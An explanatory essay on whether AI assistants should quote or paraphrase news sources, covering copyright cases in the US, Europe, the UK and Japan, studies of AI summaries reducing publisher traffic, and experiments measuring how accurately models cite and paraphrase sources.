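The US Copyright Office said in a pre-publication report in May 2025 that retrieval is less likely to be transformative when an AI system summarises or abridges articles than when it gives people links to them. Courts can consider the Office's opinion but don't have to follow it.

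OpenAI makes the opposite case in its brief against the news publishers, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It describes ChatGPT's browsing feature as a research tool that reads pages to extract facts. On the amount of copying, OpenAI says the feature selects a limited excerpt from each page, doesn't show that excerpt to the user, and limits how many words from any single source can appear in the answer, though it doesn't publicly give that limit. On market harm, it relies on the Roosevelt example, or at least the principle behind it, to argue that copyright doesn't protect a publisher from losing a reader who gets a fact from ChatGPT instead.

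OpenAI's brief is an advocate's account, but its argument about facts is strong in Stein's court, which has to follow the Google decision. Its argument about purpose is weaker. Google's snippets told searchers which books might be useful, and the judges still said the case tested the boundaries of fair use. ChatGPT's answers are often meant to finish the user's search. The brief also shows why a company might want a word limit even if no statute requires one. Under the Google decision, how much text the company lets the public see matters more than how much it copies internally.

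As a fallback, OpenAI says that publishers gave implied permission by not blocking its browsing software after it had explained how to do so. The judge in the Meltwater case rejected a similar argument. OpenAI replies that she had heard no expert evidence about robots.txt and wrongly assumed that the file couldn't distinguish between different kinds of use.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles in full if they give credit and keep the same terms, so the foundation doesn't object to long extracts in themselves. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web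 retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the foundation wants chatbots to obey the licence.

### The Ross decision and the Justice Department

A ruling on 29 September 2026 weakened OpenAI's argument that users don't see the copied text, though not decisively. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross, a start-up that had built a legal search engine. Ross's contractors had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law, to write about 25,000 training memos. The search engine never showed users the headnotes, only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. The court still held that copying the headnotes was not fair use, because Ross used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to compete directly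 with it.

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the Third Circuit's decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Madigan (2026), who writes for an alliance of copyright owners, considers it a bad sign for companies like OpenAI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the case concerned training, the tool made by Ross, the defendant, wrote no text of its own, and the ruling doesn't bind judges in New York. The ruling would pose the most risk to an assistant built to replace a particular publisher's product.

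The decision also affects how an assistant should treat other people's summaries. Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's language, so many headnotes stay close to public-domain opinions. The judges still found them original enough for copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges got the merger doctrine wrong, because there are only so many ways to state a point of law. Until another court accepts that argument, quoting the opinion itself is safer for an assistant than copying a publisher's headnote.

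The Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's fair-use defence on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI lists the US government among 20 parties whose briefs support fair use for AI training. That support helps less with retrieval, which Wikimedia's brief shows is a separable question. The department's opinion also doesn't bind the courts. Ross lost even though it had drawn the Third Circuit's attention to a Justice Department statement. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports Thomson Reuters' response that the statement didn't support Ross's defence.

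### The Times and Perplexity cases

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers each asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The publishers claim rights in more than 10.8 million articles. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November. He had not yet ruled on fair use.

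OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' text and found 24 verbatim reproductions. The longest passages either side's experts found in users' conversations had 29 and 43 words. These figures suggest that ChatGPT rarely repeats articles word for word to ordinary users. They don't measure close paraphrase, and OpenAI presents them mainly as evidence about memorised text. The publishers' experts extracted more text by using over 250 million prompts, but still less than 4.4% of each affected article on average. OpenAI contrasts this with the 16% in the Google case. That comparison makes OpenAI's position look slightly stronger than it is, because a few percent of a news report can include its main point in a way that scattered lines of a book don't.

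The publishers also use word counts, but to prove that copying happened rather than to define how much is allowed. The Times and the Daily News group seek judgment now only on articles where the copy contains at least 80% of the article's three-word sequences and shares a run of 16 words with it, and they leave the other articles to a jury.

For now, the publishers are asking Stein to rule on their retrieval and output claims only against Microsoft. They say he must settle a dispute over sanctions before he can decide those claims against OpenAI. But OpenAI has asked him to declare its browsing feature lawful, so he may have to consider retrieval in both companies' products. The parties also disagree about whether the publishers have lost any readers to ChatGPT.

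The suits against Perplexity are more directly about retrieval, because the company's main product answers questions from pages it has just found. The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, sued Perplexity in October 2024, alleging that it copied passages and attributed invented ones to them. In August 2025 a New York judge ruled that the case could stay in her court, refusing to dismiss it or move it to California. She did not decide whether Perplexity had infringed. The New York Times sued Perplexity separately in December 2025.

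### Europe

EU copyright law has a list of specific exceptions instead of a general fair-use rule, and the exception for quotation comes closest to the assistant's situation. It lets people quote a work for purposes such as criticism or review if the public can already lawfully read that work. They must name the source where possible, follow fair practice, and quote no more than the purpose requires. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that they must also connect the quotation to a thought of their own, for instance by using it to illustrate a claim or defend an opinion.

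An assistant that quotes Oakes to support a statement about the council's reasons seems to fit this description, if software can have a "thought" under the rule. One that prints three paragraphs of the ferry report with a link doesn't, because it makes no statement for the quotation to support. The exception has no word limit, but it gives companies a reason to explain what a quotation is for.

An assistant may need the exception even for very short extracts. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers for its clients' search terms and kept each term with the five words on either side. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that such an 11-word extract can be protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation, and left the Danish courts to decide whether any particular extract did. An extract from the ferry report such as "carried 212,000 passengers last year,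 barely half as many as in" would probably fail that test, but 11 words of a good poem would probably pass. A 15-word limit therefore does not guarantee safety in Europe.

A 2019 EU directive also gives press publishers a separate right to control online use of their publications by companies such as search engines and news aggregators. The right lasts two years and doesn't cover facts, links, individual words or "very short extracts". The directive doesn't define "very short extracts", but French and Italian law consider whether the extract substitutes for the article. In Italy, an extract is very short only if readers would still need to consult the whole article. Under that test, one sentence could be too long if it tells readers the main point of the story.

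*Like Company v. Google* concerns how this right applies to a chatbot. A Hungarian publisher had reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and a user asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. In April 2025 a court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice whether a chatbot communicates a press publication to the public when its answer partly matches the publisher's text. The Budapest court assumed in its question that the matching text is too long to count as a very short extract, so the Court of Justice could answer without saying where that limit lies.

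The UK's rule is similar to the EU's but somewhat looser. Since 2014, UK law has allowed quotation for criticism, review "or otherwise", if the use is fair, credits the source and takes no more than it needs. British courts have also followed the Infopaq ruling. In 2010, in another case about Meltwater, the High Court accepted that some newspaper headlines are literary works in their own right.

### Japan

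Article 47-5 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets a computerized search service show small parts of published works alongside its results. The use must be minor, which depends on the amount and proportion of the work shown, among other things. It must also be incidental to the search and must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

This rule suits a list of search results better than an assistant's answer. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs concluded in its 2024 guidance on AI that an answer based on retrieved text falls outside the rule if it contains more than a minor amount of a source's creative expression, so the company would need permission or another exception. Copyright doesn't protect facts in Japan either, so a reworded answer has much the same advantage there as in New York. The newspaper companies Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August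 2025, so Japanese courts may decide how the rule applies.

### What rewording changes

A real paraphrase of factual writing greatly lowers the legal risk. If an AI company can show that its answer shares only facts with the source, it may win before fair use is argued, as OpenAI did over the bullet-point summaries, and not have to prove anything about purpose or market harm. It may still have to defend the copy it made when it fetched the page.

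Cutting a quotation from 30 words to 14 probably makes much less legal difference. None of the US cases was decided by a difference of that size. A few words matter more in a poem or a song lyric, so Anthropic's caution about lyrics makes better legal sense than applying the same limit to a government report.

An answer that changes the words can also infringe if it keeps the source's structure. Comline, the defendant in the 1999 case that Cohere cited, sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. Because the abstracts and the articles were in different languages, a program that looked for runs of matching words would have found none. But most of the abstracts at issue followed the articles sentence by sentence and gave the facts in nearly the same order, and the Second Circuit held that they infringed.

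The close paraphrase of the ferry report has this weakness, and it also copies 54 words. It gives the newspaper's facts in the same order, except that it puts Oakes's remark after the annual loss. The quoted answer is almost certainly safer, even though it looks more like copying because its 12 borrowed words are in quotation marks.

A summary can also infringe by taking what the author made up or judged. Invented plots are the clearest example, but expert estimates also count. In 1994 the Second Circuit protected a guide to used-car prices because its figures were the editors' predictions, not a record of actual sales. An assistant that repeated a magazine's whole table of such estimates would be taking original work even if it reworded all the surrounding text. Giving one estimate, with credit, in answer to a question about one car would be much easier to defend.

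With ordinary news, an assistant can avoid most of the copyright risk by organizing its answer around the user's question. Someone who asks why a ferry is closing needs to know about the subsidy, the passenger numbers and the loss. An answer that starts from those facts will usually leave out much of the article and put the rest in a different order.

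## What costs publishers readers: the copied words or the answer itself

An answer organised around the user's question may be legally defensible and still replace a visit to a newspaper's site. A quotation limit helps preserve that visit if the reader wanted the source's own sentences, as with a poem or a well-written column, but does little if the reader only wanted the facts.

Researchers have measured fairly well how many visits AI answers cost. They know much less about which part of the answer is responsible.

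### Pew's browsing study

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025 and collected 68,879 Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the Overview on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with an Overview and 16% of pages without one.

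Google dismissed the study, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reported. The comparison does have a weakness, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than for others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word. Someone who asks what year a bridge opened may need only the date and might not have clicked on anything even without a summary. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so some pages may have differed from what people saw in March. A later paper on this research, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), acknowledges that the data can't show that the summaries caused the difference.

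Pew found that the median Google summary had 67 words and that 88% of summaries cited at least three sources. If Google had copied all of a 67-word summary in equal parts from three pages, each page would have supplied about 22 words. A limit of 14 words per source would still have let Google copy 42 of the 67 words, and it could have reworded the rest without leaving out any information.

### Hiding the summaries at random

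In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen avoided Pew's main problem by deciding at random who saw the summaries. They recruited 1,065 US users of desktop Chrome, who used a browser extension for two weeks early in 2026. For 374 of them, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the extension sent the remaining 295 to Google's AI Mode.

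For every 1,000 searches that triggered an Overview, people who could see it made about 380 clicks to outside websites, and people whose extension hid it made about 610. With the Overview visible, 72% of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% when it was hidden. The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that didn't trigger an Overview, so the summaries probably caused the difference. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%, up from 38% in their first draft.

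The experiment doesn't support Google's claims that Overviews can lead people to search more and that the visits they produce are of higher quality. Both groups made about the same number of searches, although the margin of error was roughly 17 searches on an average of 98, so Overviews may have increased searching somewhat. People who clicked through after seeing an Overview stayed on the website no longer than the others. Both groups rated their satisfaction with Google at 4.0 out of 5, so losing the summaries didn't seem to make people less satisfied.

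Nearly all the lost clicks came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page, where it reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower on the page made no measurable difference. Google chose the positions, so the two sets of searches may have differed in other ways. But if position is the cause, moving a summary down the page would help publishers more than shortening the quotations in it.

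The AI Mode group clicked through to outside sites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for the people who saw ordinary Google. Many participants dropped out of the AI Mode group or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

The experiment compares an AI summary with no summary, so it shows that the summaries reduce visits to websites, but not how many of those visits the websites would have kept if Google had copied fewer words or given less information.

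### Which sites lose visits

Google made Overviews a default part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay as a natural experiment. They compared search-engine visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with those to the same articles in German, and did the same with French. By the end of 2024, English traffic had fallen by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

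That is a much smaller drop than Agarwal and Sen found, partly because the figure covers all searches, not just those with an Overview. The data also include search engines other than Google, and only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States.

Reddit seems to have gained from AI search. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that AI search increased engagement there and helps platforms built on personal experience substantially more than those built on facts. The paper's explanation is that a fixed summary can't fully satisfy someone who wants to hear from other people. The gain shrank when Google's AI search became more interactive and could meet more of that need. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit may also have gained because Google's summaries often cite it, even though it seldom ranks among the top ordinary results.

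UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which, after people started using chatbots, their searches containing words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, while their searches for particular websites held steady. Like the Reddit pattern, this is what we would expect if people skip a website when they already have what they wanted from it. Neither finding depends on how much text the AI system copied.

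An AI answer doesn't always reduce reading. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers on The Washington Post's own website in autumn 2024. All the readers could search the newspaper's archive, and a randomly chosen group also got an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five articles. That group read 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so each person read about 6% more articles in total.

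The Post kept those readers because every follow-up search happened on its own site. When someone asks Google or ChatGPT a follow-up question, that company keeps the reader, and the next answer may draw on a different newspaper. The 6% gain therefore gives publishers a reason to build their own assistants, but it isn't evidence that other companies' assistants help them.

### How often assistants send readers on

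*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. ChatGPT sent people to an outside website in 5.4% of sessions, while 31.1% of Google searches led to one. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it, compared with 9.6% for Google.

These rates aren't strictly comparable, because a ChatGPT session can include several questions and many people use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting a letter. But the gap remained when the researchers compared the two services within the same household and alongside similar kinds of browsing.

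ChatGPT also sent a smaller share of its referrals than Google did to sites funded by advertising, by 27.5 percentage points, and a larger share to reference, academic and software sites. A newspaper funded by advertising therefore has particular reason to worry when its readers move from Google to ChatGPT. In November 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's, according to a news report that Shi and colleagues cite.

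Industry counts give a mixed picture. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. Digiday reports that many members of a British publishers' association saw click-through rates drop by 10–25% even where their search rankings were stable. But AdExchanger cites figures from the analytics firm Semrush showing that the share of searches with Overviews that ended without a click fell from more than 45% to 38% during 2025. It also reports that ChatGPT's referrals to publishers rose by 52% in a year, to 1.2 billion over three months, though that may only mean that more people were using ChatGPT. None of these counts can separate the effect of AI answers from other changes over the same period.

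### What older experiments found about excerpts

*Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments*, by Dellarocas, Sutanto and colleagues, reports the closest thing to a test of quotation length. The experiment randomly varied how much of an article's opening the Swiss news app Newscron displayed before readers decided whether to visit the newspaper's site. It ran on iPhones for two weeks in 2012 with 2,057 users. The results below are for stories where readers had only one article to choose from.

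| Characters displayed | Readers who opened the article | Average seconds before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 71.7% | 7.2 |
| 147 | 66.5% | 9.1 |
| 196 | 62.1% | 11.0 |
| 245 | 59.0% | 12.3 |
| 294 | 55.4% | 13.7 |
| 343 | 54.9% | 14.7 |

The shortest excerpt is roughly 15 words and the longest about 50, depending on the language. On the iPad version, the researchers also tested a headline and picture with no excerpt. Readers opened 4.74% of those articles, 4.59% of the ones with a 98-character excerpt and 3.75% of the ones with a 343-character excerpt. The difference between no excerpt and the shortest one was not statistically significant.

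A 98-character excerpt, about 15 words, reduced visits to newspapers little if at all, while a 343-character excerpt reduced them a lot. This fits a 15-word limit, but every excerpt was the opening of the article, so readers who got more words also got more of the news. The study didn't test a 343-character paraphrase, which might have reduced visits just as much. Readers who saw only 98 characters also had to open the article for the rest, whereas an assistant that quotes 98 characters can add the rest in its own words.

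Evidence from Wikipedia, whose editors mostly write in their own words, hints that a text can keep readers from visiting its sources without copying them. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) compared shorter and longer versions of the same articles and found that readers clicked citations less often in the longer ones. The longer versions presumably contained more information, so this study also can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

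A longer excerpt can also win readers. When Newscron listed several articles about the same event, people were somewhat more likely to choose one with a longer excerpt than its rivals. Something similar may have happened in Germany in 2014, when Google stopped showing excerpts from several Axel Springer titles in a dispute over payment and displayed only their headlines. The publisher reported that visits from Google search fell by almost 40% and visits from Google News by almost 80%, and after two weeks it let Google show excerpts again. Axel Springer had a reason to publicise large losses because it was campaigning against Google's market power. Its competitors' excerpts also stayed up, so we can't tell from this episode what would happen if every excerpt became shorter.

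Google closed its news service in Spain in December 2014 rather than pay for excerpts. Traffic to Spanish publishers fell, according to studies that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite. During an earlier contract dispute, Google News removed the Associated Press articles it hosted. *Content aggregation by platforms* found that users then became less likely to explore related coverage in depth. Both cases suggest that a page of headlines and excerpts can send publishers more readers than it takes from them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan caution against assuming the same of AI answers, because a news aggregator mainly directs people to articles, while an AI answer can leave them with nothing more to look up.

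### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies how many words an AI answer copies while keeping its information the same. Lee and colleagues propose a similar test that would hold the question and the source articles fixed and separately vary the answer's content and the placement of its citations. Testing a quotation limit would also require varying the wording.

For the ferry question, researchers could write two short answers with the same facts, one in new words and one in the newspaper's own phrases. They could also write two longer answers, one reworded and one copied, that add the vote, the closing date and the island's bus. The assistant would give each user one of the four at random, with nearly the same link in the same place. If the copied answers sent fewer people to the newspaper than the reworded ones with the same facts, the copying itself would be reducing its readership.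 If only the amount of information made a difference, a quotation limit would do very little to protect that readership.

The experiment would need a large sample because so few people click. If 8% of readers open the source after a reworded answer, researchers would need about 11,000 answers of each kind to reliably detect a drop to 7%. If only 1% do, they would need about 35,000 of each kind to detect a drop to 0.8%. An AI company could collect that many quickly. Outside researchers would find it harder. In Agarwal and Sen's study, the two main groups together made only about 29,000 searches that triggered an Overview.

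The researchers should also repeat the test with recipes, opinion columns and poems, since copying probably matters more for a poem than for a ferry timetable.

For factual questions, the existing evidence suggests that publishers lose readers because of the answer itself. Overviews reduced clicks to websites by about two-fifths, and the typical one in Pew's data was too short to have taken much wording from any single page. A low limit on verbatim copying might have changed their wording, but people would still have had their answers.

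### Five kinds of harm

Publishers lose more than visits, and a remedy for one loss may not reduce another. The table gives a rough judgment of each loss, based partly on the studies above and partly on how publishers earn money.

| Harm to the publisher | Would a shorter quotation help? | Would a more visible link help? | Would payment help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost visits | Little for facts, more for poems and columns | Somewhat | It replaces income but not readers |
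| Lost subscriptions | Little, and it may hurt | Somewhat | Only in part |
| Lost licence income | Only if buyers want the wording | No | Yes |
| Lost credit | No | Yes, if it names the source | No |
| Damage from misquotation | Slightly | Slightly | Hardly |

A website that sells advertising loses income with every visit it loses. Links recover some of those visits, but the number depends on the setting. Citations inside Google's Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's data. At The Washington Post, the share of searches that led to a cited article rose by 14 percentage points, while the share that led to an ordinary result fell by 21. The Post's readers had come to read the Post, so Google probably couldn't get the same result just by making its links bigger.

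People usually subscribe to a newspaper after visiting its site. Someone who reads its work only through an assistant never sees the offer to subscribe, and the newspaper learns nothing about what interests them. A striking quotation may persuade a few people to look for the rest of a column, though a 14-word limit makes it harder for a quotation to do this. Agarwal and Sen doubt that licence fees can make up for these lost relationships with readers, and warn that the fees could leave publishers heavily dependent on Google.

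Publishers can lose licence income when an AI company takes without payment what it would otherwise have bought, and US courts may weigh that loss when they consider fair use. A limit on how many words an assistant may copy protects the publisher of a poetry anthology, because its customers pay for the poems' exact words, but it does much less for a news agency whose customers want this morning's facts. The limit could even weaken a newspaper's bargaining position, since a company whose users are content with paraphrase has less need to pay for longer extracts. Payment is the obvious remedy, at least for publishers large enough to negotiate it.

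Credit matters to a newspaper even when readers don't click through to its site. For example, a reader may remember that ChatGPT explained a ferry closure and never learn that a local reporter sat through the council meeting to cover it. Shortening the quotation doesn't fix this, and removing it may make this worse, because an assistant normally has to name a newspaper it quotes. The simplest remedy is to name the newspaper in the sentence, where readers will see it without opening anything. A small numbered link is less effective because few people follow one. A licence fee compensates the newspaper, but readers still don't learn who did the reporting.

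Misquotation can damage a publisher even if it loses no visits. If an assistant attributes an invented remark to the Harlow Bay newspaper, readers and Maren Oakes may blame the newspaper. Quoting fewer words leaves less room for error, but a false paraphrase under the newspaper's name does the same harm. A link helps the few readers who check it. Payment can't restore trust, though a licence could require the AI company to correct errors quickly. The company can do more by checking each quotation before showing the answer.

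## Whether paraphrase loses accuracy

Most of what an assistant writes is paraphrase, and checking quotations doesn't catch errors in it. Those errors probably reach more readers than errors in quotations do. A low quotation limit is reasonable only if assistants lose little accuracy when they restate a source.

### How restating distorts

In the ferry report, Maren Oakes said that "most residents" never take the boat. If an assistant paraphrases this as "residents don't use the ferry", it drops "most" and extends the claim to everyone, including the islanders of Sker, who have no bridge and may depend on the ferry more than anyone.

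An assistant can also merge two facts into a claim the reporter never made. "Passenger numbers have halved since 2015, which costs the county £1.4 million a year" joins two true statements, but the reporter didn't write that the fall in passengers caused the loss, and the ferry may have lost money in 2015 too.

The 48-word answer in the first section has a milder form of this fault. It gives low passenger numbers and the annual loss as the county's reasons for withdrawing the subsidy. The newspaper reported both facts and Oakes's opinion, but not what persuaded the seven councillors who voted for the cut. The reader had asked for a reason, and the ones given are plausible, but the answer inferred them.

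Journalists who reviewed real assistants for the EBU in 2025 found similar errors. Gemini wrote that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in the UK, when the new law banned their sale and supply. ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience", where the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". ChatGPT also wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the crime. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began earlier, while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's reviewer thought the error was unfair to the police.

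All three answers read smoothly, and a reader could have found the errors only by checking a word or a date against the source.

### How copying misleads

An exact quotation can also mislead if it is credited to the wrong source. Oakes, a politician defending a cut, called the ferry "a boat that most residents never take". If an assistant credits those words to the newspaper, it presents her argument as a reported fact.

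Joining fragments can do more damage. An assistant could produce this quotation from the ferry report:

> "We cannot keep paying for a boat … which floods at every spring tide."

Every word of the quotation appears in the report in the same order, but in the report the causeway is what floods. The program that Zhang and colleagues used to check quotations in their clinical test would accept this quotation, because it allows an ellipsis if at least two fragments of ten or more characters appear in the same section in their original order. Most of the models in the test hardly ever used an ellipsis, so a stricter rule requiring the fragments to come from the same sentence would reject few of their quotations.

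Even an exact quotation can mislead if the assistant leaves out context about the whole page, such as its purpose or date. Worledge and colleagues describe an answer about property rights in India that accurately quoted an exam website, but the site had listed the statement as one option in a multiple-choice question. In the EBU study, Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute by quoting a satirical radio segment as though it were news. Copilot supported a claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was "underway in Oxford" with a BBC article from 2006. Quoting that article word for word wouldn't have helped unless Copilot had also given its date.

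### Comparing copied and reworded answers

Worledge and colleagues compared answers ranging from copied to reworded, which they call extractive to abstractive. They had GPT-4, then a leading model, answer questions using word-for-word quotations and as few linking words as possible. The quotations averaged 14.5 words and made up 82% of the text.

GPT-4 then rewrote each quoted answer as a full paraphrase, a condensed version, and a freer version that could add new information. All three started from the same quotations, so most of the differences between them come from the rewriting.

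The researchers also tested a plain list of source extracts, like a page of search results, and two systems that worked differently. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's software then searched for supporting sources. The other was the version of Google's Gemini available to the public in 2024.

The 480 questions included real Google searches, requests for medical advice, questions that needed facts from several passages, and requests to explain something to a third-grader. Thirty-one paid annotators rated how useful the answers seemed and judged whether the cited passages supported each sentence, while the researchers timed them.

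The most freely written answers scored up to 200% higher on perceived utility than the lists of extracts, but their share of properly cited sentences was up to 50% lower. People also took up to three times as long to check a sentence in them as in quoted answers. The 200% figure is hard to interpret because the annotators used a scale from 1 to 3, so a score could triple only by going from the lowest rating to the highest. The researchers may have rescaled the ratings first.

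The table below uses the researchers' counts to break down the fall in properly cited sentences. Sentences in the last column are also counted in the one before it. Each has a genuine citation that supports only part of the sentence.

| Type of answer | Average words | Sentences without full support from their citations | Sentences with partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 9.7% | 2.5% |
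| Paraphrased | 60 | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| Condensed | 33 | 14.8% | 9.9% |
| Rewritten with additions | 38 | 23.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4 with sources found afterwards | 34 | 56.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemini | 48 | 83.2% | 8.9% |

The two lowest-ranked systems had the largest failures, mostly in sentences with no citation. These failures have more to do with how the systems found and displayed sources than with how freely they worded their answers.

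Paraphrasing alone raised the share of sentences without full support from 9.7% to 11.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, but it made the failures harder to spot. In the quoted answers, about two-thirds of the failures were sentences with no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In the paraphrased answers, most were sentences with a real citation that supported only part of the claim, which a reader can discover only by checking. Paraphrased sentences also took over 40% longer to check than quoted ones.

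Rewording therefore reduced accuracy only a little in this experiment, but it made the remaining errors harder to find. Condensing reduced accuracy somewhat more. An assistant answering from the web may be less accurate than GPT-4 was here, because GPT-4 only had to reword a few well-chosen quotations, which is easier than restating a whole page.

The annotators also judged each citation separately. Of 1,383 sampled citations in the quoted answers, three failed to support anything in their sentence, and all three were quotations taken out of context. In the condensed answers, 23 of 998 failed, usually because GPT-4 had made the claim more specific than the source.

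Quoted answers had other weaknesses. When a user asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave the facts about both directors but didn't answer "no". The conclusion depended on both sources, so GPT-4 had no single sentence to quote for it. An explanation of the Episcopal Church for a third-grader kept the word "bicameral". A question about how often to test blood sugar produced nine quotations in a row, several of them about how the test works.

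The researchers used GPT-4, which is now far behind current models, and they generated each quoted answer ten times and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. Their figures are therefore better evidence of how the types of answer compare than of how often today's assistants fail. The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues is the closest to an update with recent models, but it measured whether quotations supported claims and didn't time anyone.

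### Choosing a quotation is harder than copying it

Zhang and colleagues used four American guidelines, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and preventing heart disease. They had a model write three questions from each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss a decision with a patient.

For each question, all fourteen models received the same guideline sections, so none could gain an advantage by searching better. The researchers told the models to answer in two or three short sentences and to attach a short verbatim quotation to each claim. A program checked the quotations against the guidelines. A DeepSeek model, given only the question, the claim and the quotations, then judged whether the quotations supported every point in the claim. This imitates a reader who wants to check an answer without opening the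 guideline.

The table shows six of the fourteen models.

| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims with full support from their quotations | Same, after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
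| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Five of these models could copy almost perfectly, but they differed widely in how well they chose what to copy. Opus 5, for example, wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The passage it quoted included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so a reader would have to take that on trust or find it in the guideline.

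For the last column, the DeepSeek model looked for the missing evidence in the sections that each model had already read. It found some for 316 of the 345 claims in which Opus 5 had added a detail that its quotation lacked, which raised Opus 5's total from 37.1% to 85.1%. A program confirmed that the new passages were real, but nobody separately checked that they supported the claims, so the 85.1% depends on the DeepSeek model's judgment.

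This makes the 37.1% less alarming. Opus 5 probably took most of those details from the guidelines but didn't quote the words that contained them. However, a reader who sees a genuine quotation beside a claim may assume that it proves the whole claim, which was usually untrue of Opus 5's quotations.

Part of the gap between models comes from the length of their claims, because a quotation has more to support in a longer claim. Just over half of the quoted claims from Opus 5 had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of those from GPT-5.4. But even among claims shorter than 25 words, the quotations fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

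The instruction to quote briefly also affected the results. When asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Opus 5 rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4 to 88.2%. Quotations became about 27% longer across all the models. In the original test, Opus 5's quotations averaged 176 characters, or nearly 30 words, and were still usually too short. A 14-word limit would have left most readers with even less of the evidence.

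The exact percentages are uncertain. Over three runs, Opus 5 averaged 41.2% and GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4%. A different judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter with both models but still found a wide gap between them. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand and agreed with the DeepSeek judge on about nine in ten. The test was relatively easy, because the guidelines contained the answer to every question. These figures don't measure whether the medical advice was correct, since a guideline can be out of date and a claim can be true even if its quotation doesn't prove it.

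### Overgeneralised research

In the same test, Opus 5 supported 645 claims with at least one exact quotation each, and about 8% of those claims overstated the quoted text. Forty made a recommendation sound stronger, for instance by turning "should" into "must", nine applied a finding to a wider group of patients, and five turned an association into a cause. For GPT-5.4, the overall figure was under 5%. The judge saw only the quotations, so other parts of the guidelines may have justified some of the stronger wording.

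Summaries of whole studies leave more room for inaccuracy. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who was studied, put past results into the present tense, or turned findings into advice. For example, "the drug reduced relapses in 120 adults" might become "the drug reduces relapses" or "doctors should prescribe the drug."

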